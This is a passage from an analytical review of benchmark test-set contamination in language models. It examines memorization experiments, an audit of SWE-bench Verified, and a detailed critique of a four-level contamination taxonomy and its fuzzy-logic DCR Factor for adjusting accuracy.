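Most of these experiments used multiple-choice questions or short answers. Recalling a full solution is harder, because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorized text. If a model had a 0.99 probability of choosing each next token correctly, it would reproduce a 100-token solution 37 percent of the time and a 400-token solution 2 percent of the time.

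In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this using MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with written solutions. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on corpora containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. The models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline with 10 copies or fewer, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies.

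A hundred copies of the test set is an unusually large leak. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2 percent of its training data. They would make up less than 0.001 percent of a 22-trillion-token corpus.

The high scores came from memorization. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero at every contamination level they report. In the fine-tuning experiments on larger models, by contrast, training on reworded questions helped with the originals. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were small and had almost no mathematical ability, so a larger model might generalize better from the same leak.

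A few copies of the test set didn't raise the scores, but they did change the models. The researchers measured the loss on the reference solutions, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. They estimated that no model trained on the clean corpus, however large, could get this loss below 3.59. Almost all the models trained on even one copy of the test set had a lower loss. A test based on loss can therefore detect a leak too small to affect the benchmark score.

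The effect also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but only halved those of models with little contamination. For the largest model with 316 copies, the same change reduced accuracy by about 45 percent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100 percent on solutions of about 400 tokens.

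Later fine-tuning on the MATH training split improved test loss for models contaminated with fewer than 10 copies but worsened it for those with more. The heavily contaminated models seem to have lost memorized solutions faster than they gained useful skill. Kocyigit and Yildirim's models, by contrast, had seen only five copies and gained a larger advantage from leaked answers after fine-tuning. The two experiments differ in many ways, including model size and when the leak occurred, so it is hard to say which result would apply to a commercial model.

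### Estimating the effect in existing models

Researchers can't retrain a finished commercial model without the leaked items. They can instead compare its score on the whole benchmark with its score on the items that appear clean. Singh and colleagues call the difference the estimated performance gain:

estimated performance gain = score on all items − score on clean items

Suppose 400 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have leaked, and a model gets 80 percent of those right but 60 percent of the clean ones. Its overall score is 68 percent, so the estimated gain from the leak is 8 points.

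Singh and colleagues applied this to 13 benchmarks and seven models whose training data they could search. For the largest Llama 1 model (65 billion parameters), the estimated gain was about 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For the smaller Pythia models, most gains were between 2 and 8 points. On the COPA and SIQA benchmarks, the search flagged up to about half the items, but the researchers found no meaningful gain for any model.

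They also used the estimates to compare matching rules. Measuring only the longest shared string worked best overall. It revealed significant gains in 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other measures. Searching only for runs of more than eight tokens missed leaks that seemed to affect scores, so by this standard the 13-word rule is too strict. Ignoring strings that occurred only once also missed such leaks.

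These gains may be overestimates. The leaked items could be easier, for example because they concern well-known facts that appear on many websites. Singh and colleagues also chose the threshold for each model and benchmark that gave the most statistically significant gain, which favors large estimates. Some thresholds were very low. For the largest Llama model on MMLU, an item counted as contaminated if its longest match covered more than 8 percent of its tokens. A match that short may be a common phrase, so it is little evidence that the question leaked and even less that the answer did.

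Low thresholds also help explain why reported contamination rates vary so much. For Llama 1's corpus, Singh and colleagues flagged more than half the items, on average, in 8 of the 13 benchmarks. Searches that required most of an item to match found much lower rates for many benchmarks. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) lists 432 reports of contamination, 317 of them involving test sets. Because it counts any rate above zero, the total shows that leaks are common but not how many affect scores.

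### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repair tasks that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026, shows how leaked answers can matter. A model receives a bug description and the project's code, then writes a fix. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. The original human-written fix is the answer key, and it is public because the tasks come from open-source projects.

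OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and they found serious problems, including flawed hidden tests, in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that the description didn't ask for. A model that failed all of the roughly 82 flawed tasks but solved everything else would score about 84 percent, which is higher than the best published score of 80.9 percent.

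A model that remembers the original fix can pass such tests when an equally capable model that doesn't would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web framework in question, had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1.

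The model seems to have learned this from Django's release notes. The notes include a detail that the hidden tests require, but they don't contain the task description or the fix. This would probably be a semantic-level leak under the four-level taxonomy, even though it revealed the most important part of the answer.

Claude Opus 4.5 showed more direct recall when GPT-5 questioned it, quoting a comment from the changed code word for word. This points to label-level exposure, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall or how many points recall added to its score. GPT-5 could see the correct fix during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strongest cases.

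OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI found fewer and weaker signs of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But in a later audit, it estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. If some of those tasks also have tests that require unstated details, even a small leak could give a model points it couldn't earn by writing good code.

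## Does the damage to scores grow from level to level?

When Xu and colleagues ranked the four levels by severity in their 2024 survey, they had no experiment that compared them. In *DCR*, Xu and colleagues came closest to one by training nine models on material for each level and measuring the change in accuracy. Average accuracy rose at every step from the semantic level to the label level. But the experiment can't show how much worse it is to leak questions with their answers than without them, because the text used for the data level contained no test questions and probably contained answers.

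### The injection experiment

Two of the models, InstructLM-500M and InstructLM-1.3B, had been trained from scratch on RefinedWeb, an open web corpus. The other seven were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model and each of three benchmarks, Xu and colleagues trained one version per contamination level. This produced 108 contaminated versions, for a total of 117 models with the nine originals.

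They collected about 10 million tokens for each level and capped contaminated text at 15 percent of the training mix. The rest came from RefinedWeb. Each version was trained on its mix three times.

| Level | Contaminated text |
|---|---|
| Semantic (L1) | Research papers on the same task that don't cite the benchmark, Wikipedia pages about the task, and extras such as news articles for LIAR2 and math textbooks for GSM8K |
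| Information (L2) | Research papers that cite the benchmark |
| Data (L3) | The benchmark's training split |
| Label (L4) | The benchmark's test split, with labels |

The next table shows percent accuracy on the test split, averaged over three attempts.

| Benchmark | Model | Original | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | InstructLM-1.3B | 29.2 | 39.2 | 41.1 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
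| SST-2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
| SST-2 | Average of all nine | 77.2 | 79.7 | 80.6 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| LIAR2 | InstructLM-1.3B | 15.6 | 24.3 | 25.3 | 29.2 | 29.9 |
| LIAR2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 26.5 | 29.8 | 32.2 | 45.7 |
| LIAR2 | Qwen2.5-32B | 29.8 | 31.4 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 52.2 |
| LIAR2 | Average of all nine | 21.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 31.8 | 40.4 |
| GSM8K | InstructLM-1.3B | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
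| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.5 | 63.7 | 64.3 | 73.6 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K | Average of all nine | 40.6 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 51.8 | 52.4 |

The averages fit the claimed order, but the gains come at different levels on different benchmarks. Almost all of the gain on GSM8K comes at L3, while the largest gains on LIAR2 come at L1 and L4. On SST-2, the two InstructLM models gained about 50 points at L3, while the four largest Qwen models started at around 95 percent and never gained more than 2.5 points. Xu and colleagues think the Qwen models had already trained on SST-2. That is plausible for a benchmark from 2013, but these models may just be good at judging whether a film review is positive.

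In 19 of the 27 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose at every step from L1 to L4. In the other eight, it fell at ten steps in total. For example, Qwen2.5-32B lost a point on LIAR2 between L2 and L3. *SSA*, by Xu and colleagues, reports nearly identical LIAR2 scores but describes the rise as monotonic.

The largest of the ten falls is 2.3 points, and none is statistically significant on its own if we treat the scores as independent. But four of them form a pattern on GSM8K, where four of the five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer scored lower at L4 than at L3, while all four larger models scored higher.

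### What the L3 and L4 texts contained

Under the definitions in *DCR*, the training split belongs to the information level (L2). The text used for L3 came from that split, so the experiment has two versions of L2 and none of L3.

It is also unclear whether the L3 text included labels. The main text of *DCR* describes it as unlabeled, but the appendix shows only templates with labels and presents them as the format for both levels. Each template names the benchmark and its task, then lists lines of the form "[item] is [label]" for SST-2 and LIAR2, or questions with answers for GSM8K.

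Judging by the scores, the L3 training data seems to have included labels. InstructLM-1.3B's score on SST-2 rose from 41.1 percent at L2 to 94.6 percent at L3. Unlabeled film-review sentences would teach a model very little about which ones to call positive, whereas 67,300 labeled examples are more than enough. Similarly, Qwen2.5-0.5B's score on GSM8K rose from 15.9 to 30.3 percent, which is hard to explain if the model had only been trained on more questions without their answers.

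If the labels were included, L3 was ordinary supervised training. The 94.6 percent is then a legitimate score on test sentences that the added text did not contain. It isn't a zero-shot score, but the model could have reached it without memorizing test items.

The step from L3 to L4 therefore compares training on similar labeled examples with training on the labeled test items themselves. To isolate the effect of leaked answers, researchers have to train models on the same test items with and without their answers, as Jiang and colleagues did with GPT-2. Even within summarization, the size of the gap they found between the two kinds of leak depended on the metric. An automatic rating of coherence was 0.54 with no leak, 0.51 when only the articles leaked (a drop small enough to be chance), and 0.64 when the reference summaries leaked too.

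L1 and L2 both consist largely of research papers, so comparing them mostly means comparing papers that don't cite a benchmark with papers that do. The L1 text also contained no deliberately reworded test questions, which are the strongest form of semantic contamination. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of murder mysteries, semantic duplicates raised accuracy about as much as exact ones. If L1 had included that kind of material, it might have produced higher scores than L3.

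L3 used the training splits and L4 used the much smaller test splits, so the levels also differed in either how often each item appeared or how much text the models trained on. The training split has 37 times as many items as the test split in SST-2, 8 times as many in LIAR2 and nearly 6 times as many in GSM8K. If Xu and colleagues used equal amounts of text at both levels, each test item appeared many times more often than each training item. If they used equal numbers of copies of each item, the L3 models had far more text to learn from.

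*DCR* gives about 10 million tokens for every level, which suggests equal amounts, but *SSA* calls the L3 material "more voluminous". Neither paper gives the number of copies, which could be large because LIAR2's test statements total only about 41,000 tokens. Filling 15 percent of a 10-million-token mix with them would take about 37 copies, and each model was trained on the mix three times.

### Scores below chance

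InstructLM-1.3B's original score on SST-2 was 29.2 percent. Xu and colleagues attribute this low score to a lack of prior exposure, but that alone should leave the model near the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

The likely cause is the format of the answers. The evaluation scores the label that follows a marker such as "Label:", so a response with no recognizable label presumably counts as wrong. If the model guessed at random whenever it gave a usable answer, a score of 29 percent would mean that it gave one about 58 percent of the time. The 41 percent score at L2 would mean that it did so about 82 percent of the time, with no improvement in judging sentiment. Papers about sentiment analysis frequently use the words "positive" and "negative", which may be enough to make a small model produce them more often.

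Some LIAR2 scores may also have risen because the models answered "false" more often. "False" is the most common label, with 6,605 of the 22,962 statements. If the test split has the same proportions, a model that always answered "false" would score about 29 percent. Seven of the nine original models scored below that. At L1, Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 16.3 to 28.8 percent and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 17.3 to 29.0. These two models may instead have learned something about political claims from the news articles. Counting each model's answers by label would help to settle the question.

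Continued training can change a model's answers whatever the text is about. Xu and colleagues compared the contaminated versions with the original models, not with versions trained for equally long on clean RefinedWeb text alone. Some of the apparent effect of the semantic level could therefore come from the extra training.

These problems matter most at the bottom of the scale, where the gains are small and the models often do no better than always giving the same answer. They matter less for the large LIAR2 gains at L4, because a model needs more than a usable format or a good guess about the most common label to score 50 percent on a six-way task.

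### Model size and the test answers

The table shows how many points each model gained or lost between L3 and L4.

| Model | SST-2 | LIAR2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructLM-500M | +0.5 | +1.9 | −2.3 |
| InstructLM-1.3B | +0.3 | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +8.4 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.1 | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.1 | +5.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.4 | +13.5 | +3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.3 | +15.3 | +4.3 |
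| Qwen2.5-32B | +1.7 | +19.5 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +2.1 | +16.8 | +1.8 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the drops in GSM8K scores to the sizes of the benchmark's splits. The training split is much larger than the test split, so the L3 text was more varied. They suggest that small models gained mainly by generalizing from many examples, while models with at least 7 billion parameters were better at memorizing the test answers.

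This fits both the table and Bordt and colleagues' finding that a few leaked copies help large models more than small ones. But if it is right, the order of L3 and L4 on GSM8K depends partly on how many problems its creators put in each split. A benchmark with a small training split might produce the expected order even in small models.

Xu and colleagues also propose that models below about 1 billion parameters can't reliably exploit injected data on LIAR2 and GSM8K, while those above about 7 billion gain steadily even from L1 and L2. The scores don't divide so clearly by model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B nearly doubled its GSM8K score at L3, and Qwen2.5-32B scored slightly lower on GSM8K at L1 than before any injection.

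Even the largest models fell far short of memorizing the test set. The best of them scored 52.2 percent after training on the whole LIAR2 test set with its labels. A mismatch in the labels may have contributed to the low score. LIAR2 labels 3,603 of its statements "barely true", but the evaluation prompt offers "mostly false" instead. If the injected text used the original label, a model that remembered it would have been marked wrong.

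The same research group got a very different result from a later label-level injection. In *LiveFact* (2026), a paper on another fake-news benchmark, a contaminated version of Qwen3-30B scored 99.89 percent. The earlier experiment also injected test items with their labels, but its largest models scored about 50 percent. The contamination level alone is therefore a poor predictor of how high a contaminated score will be.

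### Dose and timing

Xu and colleagues tested their models right after the injection, when the effect of a leak should be close to its peak. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that the GSM8K accuracy of a Qwen2.5-1.5B model spiked at the time of the leak and then fell back. In *DCR*, the same base model gained 3.6 points on GSM8K from the label-level injection. That gain might also have disappeared after a few billion tokens of clean text, although later fine-tuning could have brought some of it back.

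Contamination affects scores for longer when the test questions are repeated more often. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication of Bordt and colleagues' work on forgetting, done alongside other experiments in a single training run. The effect again grew with the number of copies and faded with further training. In the replication, however, questions inserted 144 times still had a statistically significant effect after five times the Chinchilla amount of further data. Bordt and colleagues had found no remaining advantage.

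The replication also found, oddly, that after the same further training the effect was significant for the questions with the fewest copies but not for those with intermediate numbers. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed systematically from the start. If so, the choice of questions can produce small differences between levels that look like the effect of a small leak.

The effect of model size also depends on when the leak happened during training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), which covers the same kind of MATH experiment as Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, reports that larger models lost their advantage from contamination more readily when training continued beyond the compute-optimal amount. Large models may therefore gain more than small ones from a recent leak, but no more from an old one.

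Label-level exposure can also barely raise scores if the test is too hard for the model. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large 60 copies of the MMLU questions with their answers, and its accuracy went from 22.9 to 23.9 percent, still below chance. By contrast, Qwen2.5-0.5B gained 12.5 points on LIAR2 from semantic-level text. Predicting a leak's effect therefore requires knowing the dose, the model and the task as well as the level. The comparison doesn't show that semantic-level exposure is worse, because the models and benchmarks differ.

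### Leaked items and altered items

An increase in accuracy counts as damage only if it overstates what the model can do on new items. *DCR* can't measure this at L4, because the whole test split had leaked, leaving no items for comparison.

*SSA* offers a partial substitute. Xu and colleagues replaced the names in the test statements with invented ones and retested the same LIAR2 models. The table shows percent accuracy at L3 and L4 on the original and altered statements.

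| Model | Original items, L3 | Original items, L4 | Altered items, L3 | Altered items, L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructLM-500M | 30.2 | 32.1 | 27.0 | 19.8 |
| InstructLM-1.3B | 29.2 | 29.9 | 27.9 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2 | 45.7 | 27.7 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.5 | 48.9 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.8 | 52.2 | 25.8 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.5 | 51.3 | 28.2 | 30.3 |

In the four largest models, L4's advantage over L3 shrank from 13–20 points to 2–5 points. In the two InstructLM models, L4 scored 7–9 points lower than L3. Most of the models' gain from the test answers seems to have been tied to the exact statements. Xu and colleagues suggest that the L3 text taught the InstructLM models something more general because it was more plentiful and had no labels. The larger amount of text is a plausible reason, but the labeled templates in the appendix conflict with the claim that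 the L3 text had no labels.

Altered items are an imperfect substitute for new ones because a model may still recognize a statement after its names change, and some statements stop being true when they are about an invented person. The contaminated Qwen3-30B in *LiveFact* lost 15 points after a similar change of names, scoring 84.77 percent. That score alone is not enough to tell how much of the remaining accuracy came from ability and how much from recognizing the rest of the sentence.

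A better test of the severity claim would leak half of a benchmark's test items and hold back the other half. Six copies of the same model would each train on different material: the leaked questions alone, the leaked questions with answers, reworded versions of those questions alone, reworded versions with answers, facts about the benchmark, or clean text only. Every copy would get the same total amount of training, and every leaked item would appear equally often. Scores on the held-back half would show how much of each copy's gain carried over to new questions.

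Training six versions for three passes each would take only about 84 GPU-hours, since one pass through the training mix in *DCR* took 4.67 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model.

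## Can the four levels be combined into one corrected score?

In *DCR*, Xu and colleagues combine evidence from the four levels into a number between 0 and 1, the DCR Factor, and use it to mark down a model's accuracy:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − DCR Factor)

A model with an accuracy of 80 percent and a factor of 0.25 gets an adjusted accuracy of 60 percent. The method needs few resources and no access to the training data. But the published results give little reason to treat adjusted accuracy as an estimate of a model's score on new items. The factor seems to rise with both general knowledge and contamination, and its rules can penalize a model more for having learned facts about a benchmark than for having learned the answers.

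### The test sheet

The evaluator starts by writing a test sheet, a list of questions for each level. Ideally the benchmark's creators would supply these questions. The table gives examples for LIAR2.

| Level | Example of a question | What counts as contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic (L1) | Is or was Trump the US president? | Familiarity with the subject |
| Information (L2) | How large are LIAR2's splits? | An answer that is at least roughly correct |
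| Data (L3) and label (L4) | Here is half of a LIAR2 statement. What is the rest? | Text close to the real statement |

The data and label levels share one list of example questions, none of which includes a label. One of the questions is whether a given statement is in LIAR2. A model that answers yes to everything would look contaminated on that question, unless the evaluator also asks about statements that aren't in the benchmark.

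Someone then judges whether each answer shows contamination, and the score for a level is the share of answers that do. If 14 of 20 answers show contamination, the score is 0.70.

Xu and colleagues chose 20 questions per level after testing different numbers with Qwen2.5-7B on LIAR2. Their measure of error fell from 12.5 points with 5 questions to 3.9 with 20, but only to 3.6 with 50. They estimate that 20 questions take about 100 minutes of work for the original model and its four contaminated versions together. Twenty is still a small sample, so a model that would show contamination on half of all possible questions could easily score 0.4 or 0.6 on a particular set of 20.

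The researchers judged the answers themselves, then tested whether language models could do it for them. The table shows how often two OpenAI models gave the same verdict as the researchers on 3,600 answers about LIAR2.

| Checker | Agreement | Cost for 3,600 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | $0.41 |
| o3-mini, lowest reasoning setting | 83% | $12.48 |
| o3-mini, medium | 87% | $40.37 |
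| o3-mini, high | 92% | $86.02 |

At the highest setting, checking one model's 80 answers would cost about $1.90, and the checker would disagree with the researchers on about six of them. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

### How fuzzy logic turns four scores into one

The next step is to judge from the four scores how severe the contamination is. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in the 1960s, lets a description apply to a degree, so a score of 0.25 can be partly low and partly medium. This avoids the jump created by a fixed cutoff such as 0.5, where scores of 0.49 and 0.51 would lead to different verdicts. The degree to which a description applies is called its membership and ranges from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

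Xu and colleagues use three descriptions for the scores:

| Description | Starts to apply | Applies fully | Stops applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | – | 0 to 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.6 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.8 to 1 | – |

Membership changes linearly between these points. A score of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from 0.3 down to 0.1, so its membership in Low is 0.25. It is also a quarter of the way from 0.2 up to 0.4, so its membership in Medium is 0.25 too.

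The factor has its own five descriptions. Negligible applies fully up to 0.1 and fades out by 0.3. Minor, Moderate and Significant peak at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and each fades out by 0.2 above and below its peak. Severe begins to apply at 0.7 and applies fully from 0.9.

Five rules connect the scores to these descriptions. A condition joined by "and" is as strong as its weakest part, and one joined by "or" is as strong as its strongest part. In one published example, Qwen2.5-14B had scores of 0.70, 0.13, 0.50 and 0.28 on GSM8K after the data-level injection. The memberships are:

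- L1: 0.67 High
- L2: 0.85 Low
- L3: 1 Medium
- L4: 0.10 Low and 0.40 Medium

The next table applies the five rules to these values.

| Condition | Strength | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All four levels are Low | 0 | Negligible |
| L3 or L4 is High | 0 | Severe |
| L1 or L2 is High | 0.67 | Significant |
| Average Medium membership of the four levels | (0 + 0 + 1 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.35 | Moderate |
| L1 is Medium or L2 is Low | 0.85 | Minor |

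These conclusions are combined into one number by drawing each as a hill on a line from 0 to 1. The hill for Minor is a triangle that peaks at 0.3. The strength of a rule sets the height at which its hill is cut off, so the hill for Minor has a flat top at 0.85. The outline of all the hills together forms a single shape, and the factor is its centroid, the point on the line where the shape would balance. Here that point is about 0.491, which agrees with the published factor of 0.4913. Applying the factor lowers the model's accuracy from 74.2 percent to an adjusted 37.8 percent.

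Xu and colleagues built the system with scikit-fuzzy, an open-source Python library, and deliberately left its settings untuned. They could have tuned the settings to match the contamination they injected, but ordinary evaluators wouldn't have contaminated and uncontaminated copies of a model to tune on. They also argue that fuzzy logic suits the subject because the levels have fuzzy definitions. This is a fair reason to avoid sharp thresholds, but it doesn't determine how much accuracy to subtract.

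### Robust or insensitive?

To test the system's robustness, Xu and colleagues changed the L3 score in this example from 0.50 to 0. The factor fell only from 0.4913 to 0.4907, whereas a plain average of the four scores would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.28.

They count this stability as an advantage, and it would be one if the 0.50 were a mistake by the person checking the answers. But if it was correct, half of the answers to the data-level questions showed signs that the model had seen test material, and removing all that evidence changes the adjusted accuracy by less than 0.05 points.

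The stability is also partly coincidental. An L3 score of 0.50 counts only toward Moderate, whose hill is centered on 0.5. The factor was already close to 0.5, so shrinking that hill hardly moved it. Raising the L3 score to 1 would trigger the Severe rule and move the factor to about 0.61.

Applying the published rules to some extreme cases reveals a bigger problem. The last column shows what happens to an accuracy of 80 percent.

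| What the model's answers reveal | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | Factor | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 64% |
| Only the topic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Only facts about the benchmark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Only test items and their answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 32% |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 16% |

A model exposed only to facts about the benchmark loses more of its score than one exposed to all the test items and their answers. This contradicts the severity order the taxonomy is based on and is not supported by the experiments on leaked facts.

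The fifth rule causes the reversal. It rates contamination as minor whenever the L2 score is low, whatever the other three scores are. When a model has memorized the test set but can't describe the benchmark, the system rates the contamination as both severe and minor, and the centroid falls between the two. Plots in *DCR* show the same effect in less extreme cases. With L2 at 0.15 and L4 at 0.85, the factor stays between about 0.58 and 0.62 for every combination of L1 and L3 scores.

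A higher score can lower the factor. If L3 and L4 are both 1, raising L1 and L2 from 0.6 to 1 reduces the factor from about 0.83 to 0.80, because the stronger Significant conclusion moves the balance point away from Severe.

### The missing zero

The published rules also give a surprising result in the first row of the table, where a model with no sign of contamination gets a factor of about 0.20 and loses a fifth of its score. This is again due to the fifth rule, since an L2 score of 0 is Low and therefore counts toward Minor.

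Yet Xu and colleagues report a factor of exactly 0 in 11 of their 135 results, including all the results for the two original InstructLM models. The published rules never produce a factor below 0.20, and the smallest factor above 0 in the results is 0.207. The paper mentions setting any factor below 0.02 to 0 because such small values could be random. Under the published rules, that adjustment would never apply, so it can't explain the zeros.

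The most likely explanation is an extra rule that gives a factor of 0 to models with few or no contaminated answers. The paper doesn't describe such a rule, but the method's code is public and could be checked for one. If the rule exists, it creates the kind of jump that fuzzy logic is supposed to prevent. Two models with 60 percent accuracy could differ by a single contaminated answer, and one would keep its score while the other dropped to 48 percent.

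### The claim of less than 4 percent error

Xu and colleagues report that adjusted accuracy is, on average, within 4 percent of an uncontaminated baseline, with average errors of 3.4 points on SST-2, 3.7 on LIAR2 and 2.8 on GSM8K. How good these results are depends on the baseline.

The paper compares each contaminated model's adjusted accuracy with that of the original model. The original Qwen2.5-3B, for example, scored 50.7 percent on GSM8K, which the factor reduced to 37.0. After the data-level injection, it scored 61.5 percent, which the factor reduced to 38.9. The paper describes 38.9 as a close match to the model's "clean test performance", but nobody measured a clean performance of 37 percent, because that figure was calculated with the method under test.

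An error defined this way also shrinks when the factors are large. If every model had a factor of 1, every adjusted accuracy would be 0, and so would the average error. A fairer comparison measures how much the injections changed each score relative to its starting value. The table shows this relative change for the seven Qwen models, averaged over the four injections.

| Benchmark | Change in raw accuracy | Change in adjusted accuracy | Raw change as a share of the original | Adjusted change as a share of the original |
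|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.3 points | 2.5 points | 3% | 7% |
| LIAR2 | 10.4 points | 3.6 points | 44% | 29% |
| GSM8K | 7.2 points | 3.0 points | 14% | 11% |

The adjustment removed about a third of the relative change in scores on LIAR2 and a quarter on GSM8K, but it made scores less stable on SST-2. It also did not reduce some of the largest relative gains. Training on the LIAR2 test answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's raw accuracy from 24.4 to 45.7 percent, a factor of 1.87, and its adjusted accuracy from 10.5 to 19.9 percent, a factor of 1.89.

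The InstructLM models provide a better test because their original factor was 0, so the baseline is a measured score. On SST-2, their adjusted accuracy after the L3 and L4 injections was 12 to 13 points above the baseline. On GSM8K, the adjusted accuracies after the L3 injection were 8.8 and 9.7 percent, nearly double the original 5 percent.

The raw SST-2 scores had risen by 63 to 66 points, so the adjustment removed most of the increase, but it is unclear whether it should have. If the L3 text included labels, as the scores suggest, the models may really have learned to classify film reviews, and InstructLM-1.3B's adjusted accuracy of 41 percent would then be much too low rather than 12 points too high.

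### Adjusted scores below chance

Qwen2.5-7B scored 94.6 percent on SST-2 before any injection. Its factor was 0.676, so its adjusted accuracy was 30.7 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Xu and colleagues interpret the 30.7 percent as a sign that the model would do very badly on truly new examples. That can't be right if the model understands the task well enough to answer "positive" or "negative". Even if it had memorized every answer it could and guessed the rest, it would score about 50 percent on new sentences. The same problem affects LIAR2, where random guessing would score 16.7 percent and six of the seven original Qwen models have adjusted accuracies between 10 and 14 percent.

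A simple repair would be to discount only the part of the score above chance:

adjusted accuracy = chance + (accuracy − chance) × (1 − DCR Factor)

For Qwen2.5-7B on SST-2, this gives 50 + 44.6 × 0.324, or about 64 percent. A model could at least get that score on new sentences, but the estimate is only as reliable as the factor.

### What the factor measures

Xu and colleagues support the factor by showing that it correlates with accuracy (0.92 on SST-2, 0.66 on LIAR2 and 0.86 on GSM8K). They conclude that the factor reflects how much contamination inflates scores. But accuracy also depends on ability. A large model will usually contain more information about fake news than a small one and also classify political statements better, so the correlation could be high even if no benchmark had leaked.

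The factor often doesn't rise when contamination raises a particular model's score, which is a more relevant test. Training on the GSM8K test answers raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 64.3 to 80.1 percent, but its factor fell slightly, from 0.659 to 0.656. In 15 of the 27 pairings of nine models with three benchmarks, the factor was lower after training on the test answers than after training on the training split. Xu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models were already so contaminated that new exposure partly replaced or saturated what they had learned. This might explain why the factor stays level, but the models' accuracy rose, so they had learned something new.

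The original models' results on GSM8K suggest that the factor partly measures general knowledge.

| Model | Factor | Accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructLM-1.3B | 0.00 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.21 | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.22 | 37.5% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.27 | 50.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 | 59.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 61.9% | 32.2% |
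| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 65.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.66 | 64.3% | 21.9% |

After adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model looks worse at grade-school math than the 1.5-billion-parameter model. That ranking is hard to believe, and so is the implication that contamination accounts for two-thirds of the largest model's correct answers. Some of the increase in the factor may still reflect real contamination, because large models memorize more.

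The semantic questions are a likely cause. Xu and colleagues tell evaluators to count an answer as contaminated if it shows exposure that general knowledge would not normally explain, but their own example questions don't follow this advice. Almost any competent model can say who Trump is or describe the challenges of building a fake-news detector. Under the published rules, a model that answers all the semantic questions well and reveals nothing else gets a factor of 0.50. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B have the same reported factor on SST-2, although other combinations of scores could also produce it.

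The opposite error is also possible, because contamination can be detected only if the model is capable enough to show it. The two InstructLM models had a factor of 0 on GSM8K even after training on papers that cite the benchmark. Their accuracy barely changed, so leaving it unadjusted did no harm. But a test that depends on good answers will tend to find more contamination in better models.

### The case for a cheap check

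Xu and colleagues describe adjusted accuracy as a result that takes the risk of contamination into account, not as a model's true performance with all contamination removed. This makes a score below chance less absurd, because the score is a penalty rather than a prediction. But they repeatedly depart from this reading, for example when they treat 30.7 percent as evidence about performance on new examples. Readers who see "adjusted accuracy" beside a benchmark score will probably make the same mistake.

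Their practical argument is stronger. They say developers rarely use sophisticated detection methods because searching trillions of tokens is expensive and doesn't improve the resulting model. Many of these methods also produce figures that are hard to interpret. An evaluator can complete a test sheet in an afternoon using only the model's answers, and anyone who doubts a verdict can read the answer it is based on. The test sheet doesn't yet cover tasks such as translation and summarization, and the largest model tested had 72 billion parameters.

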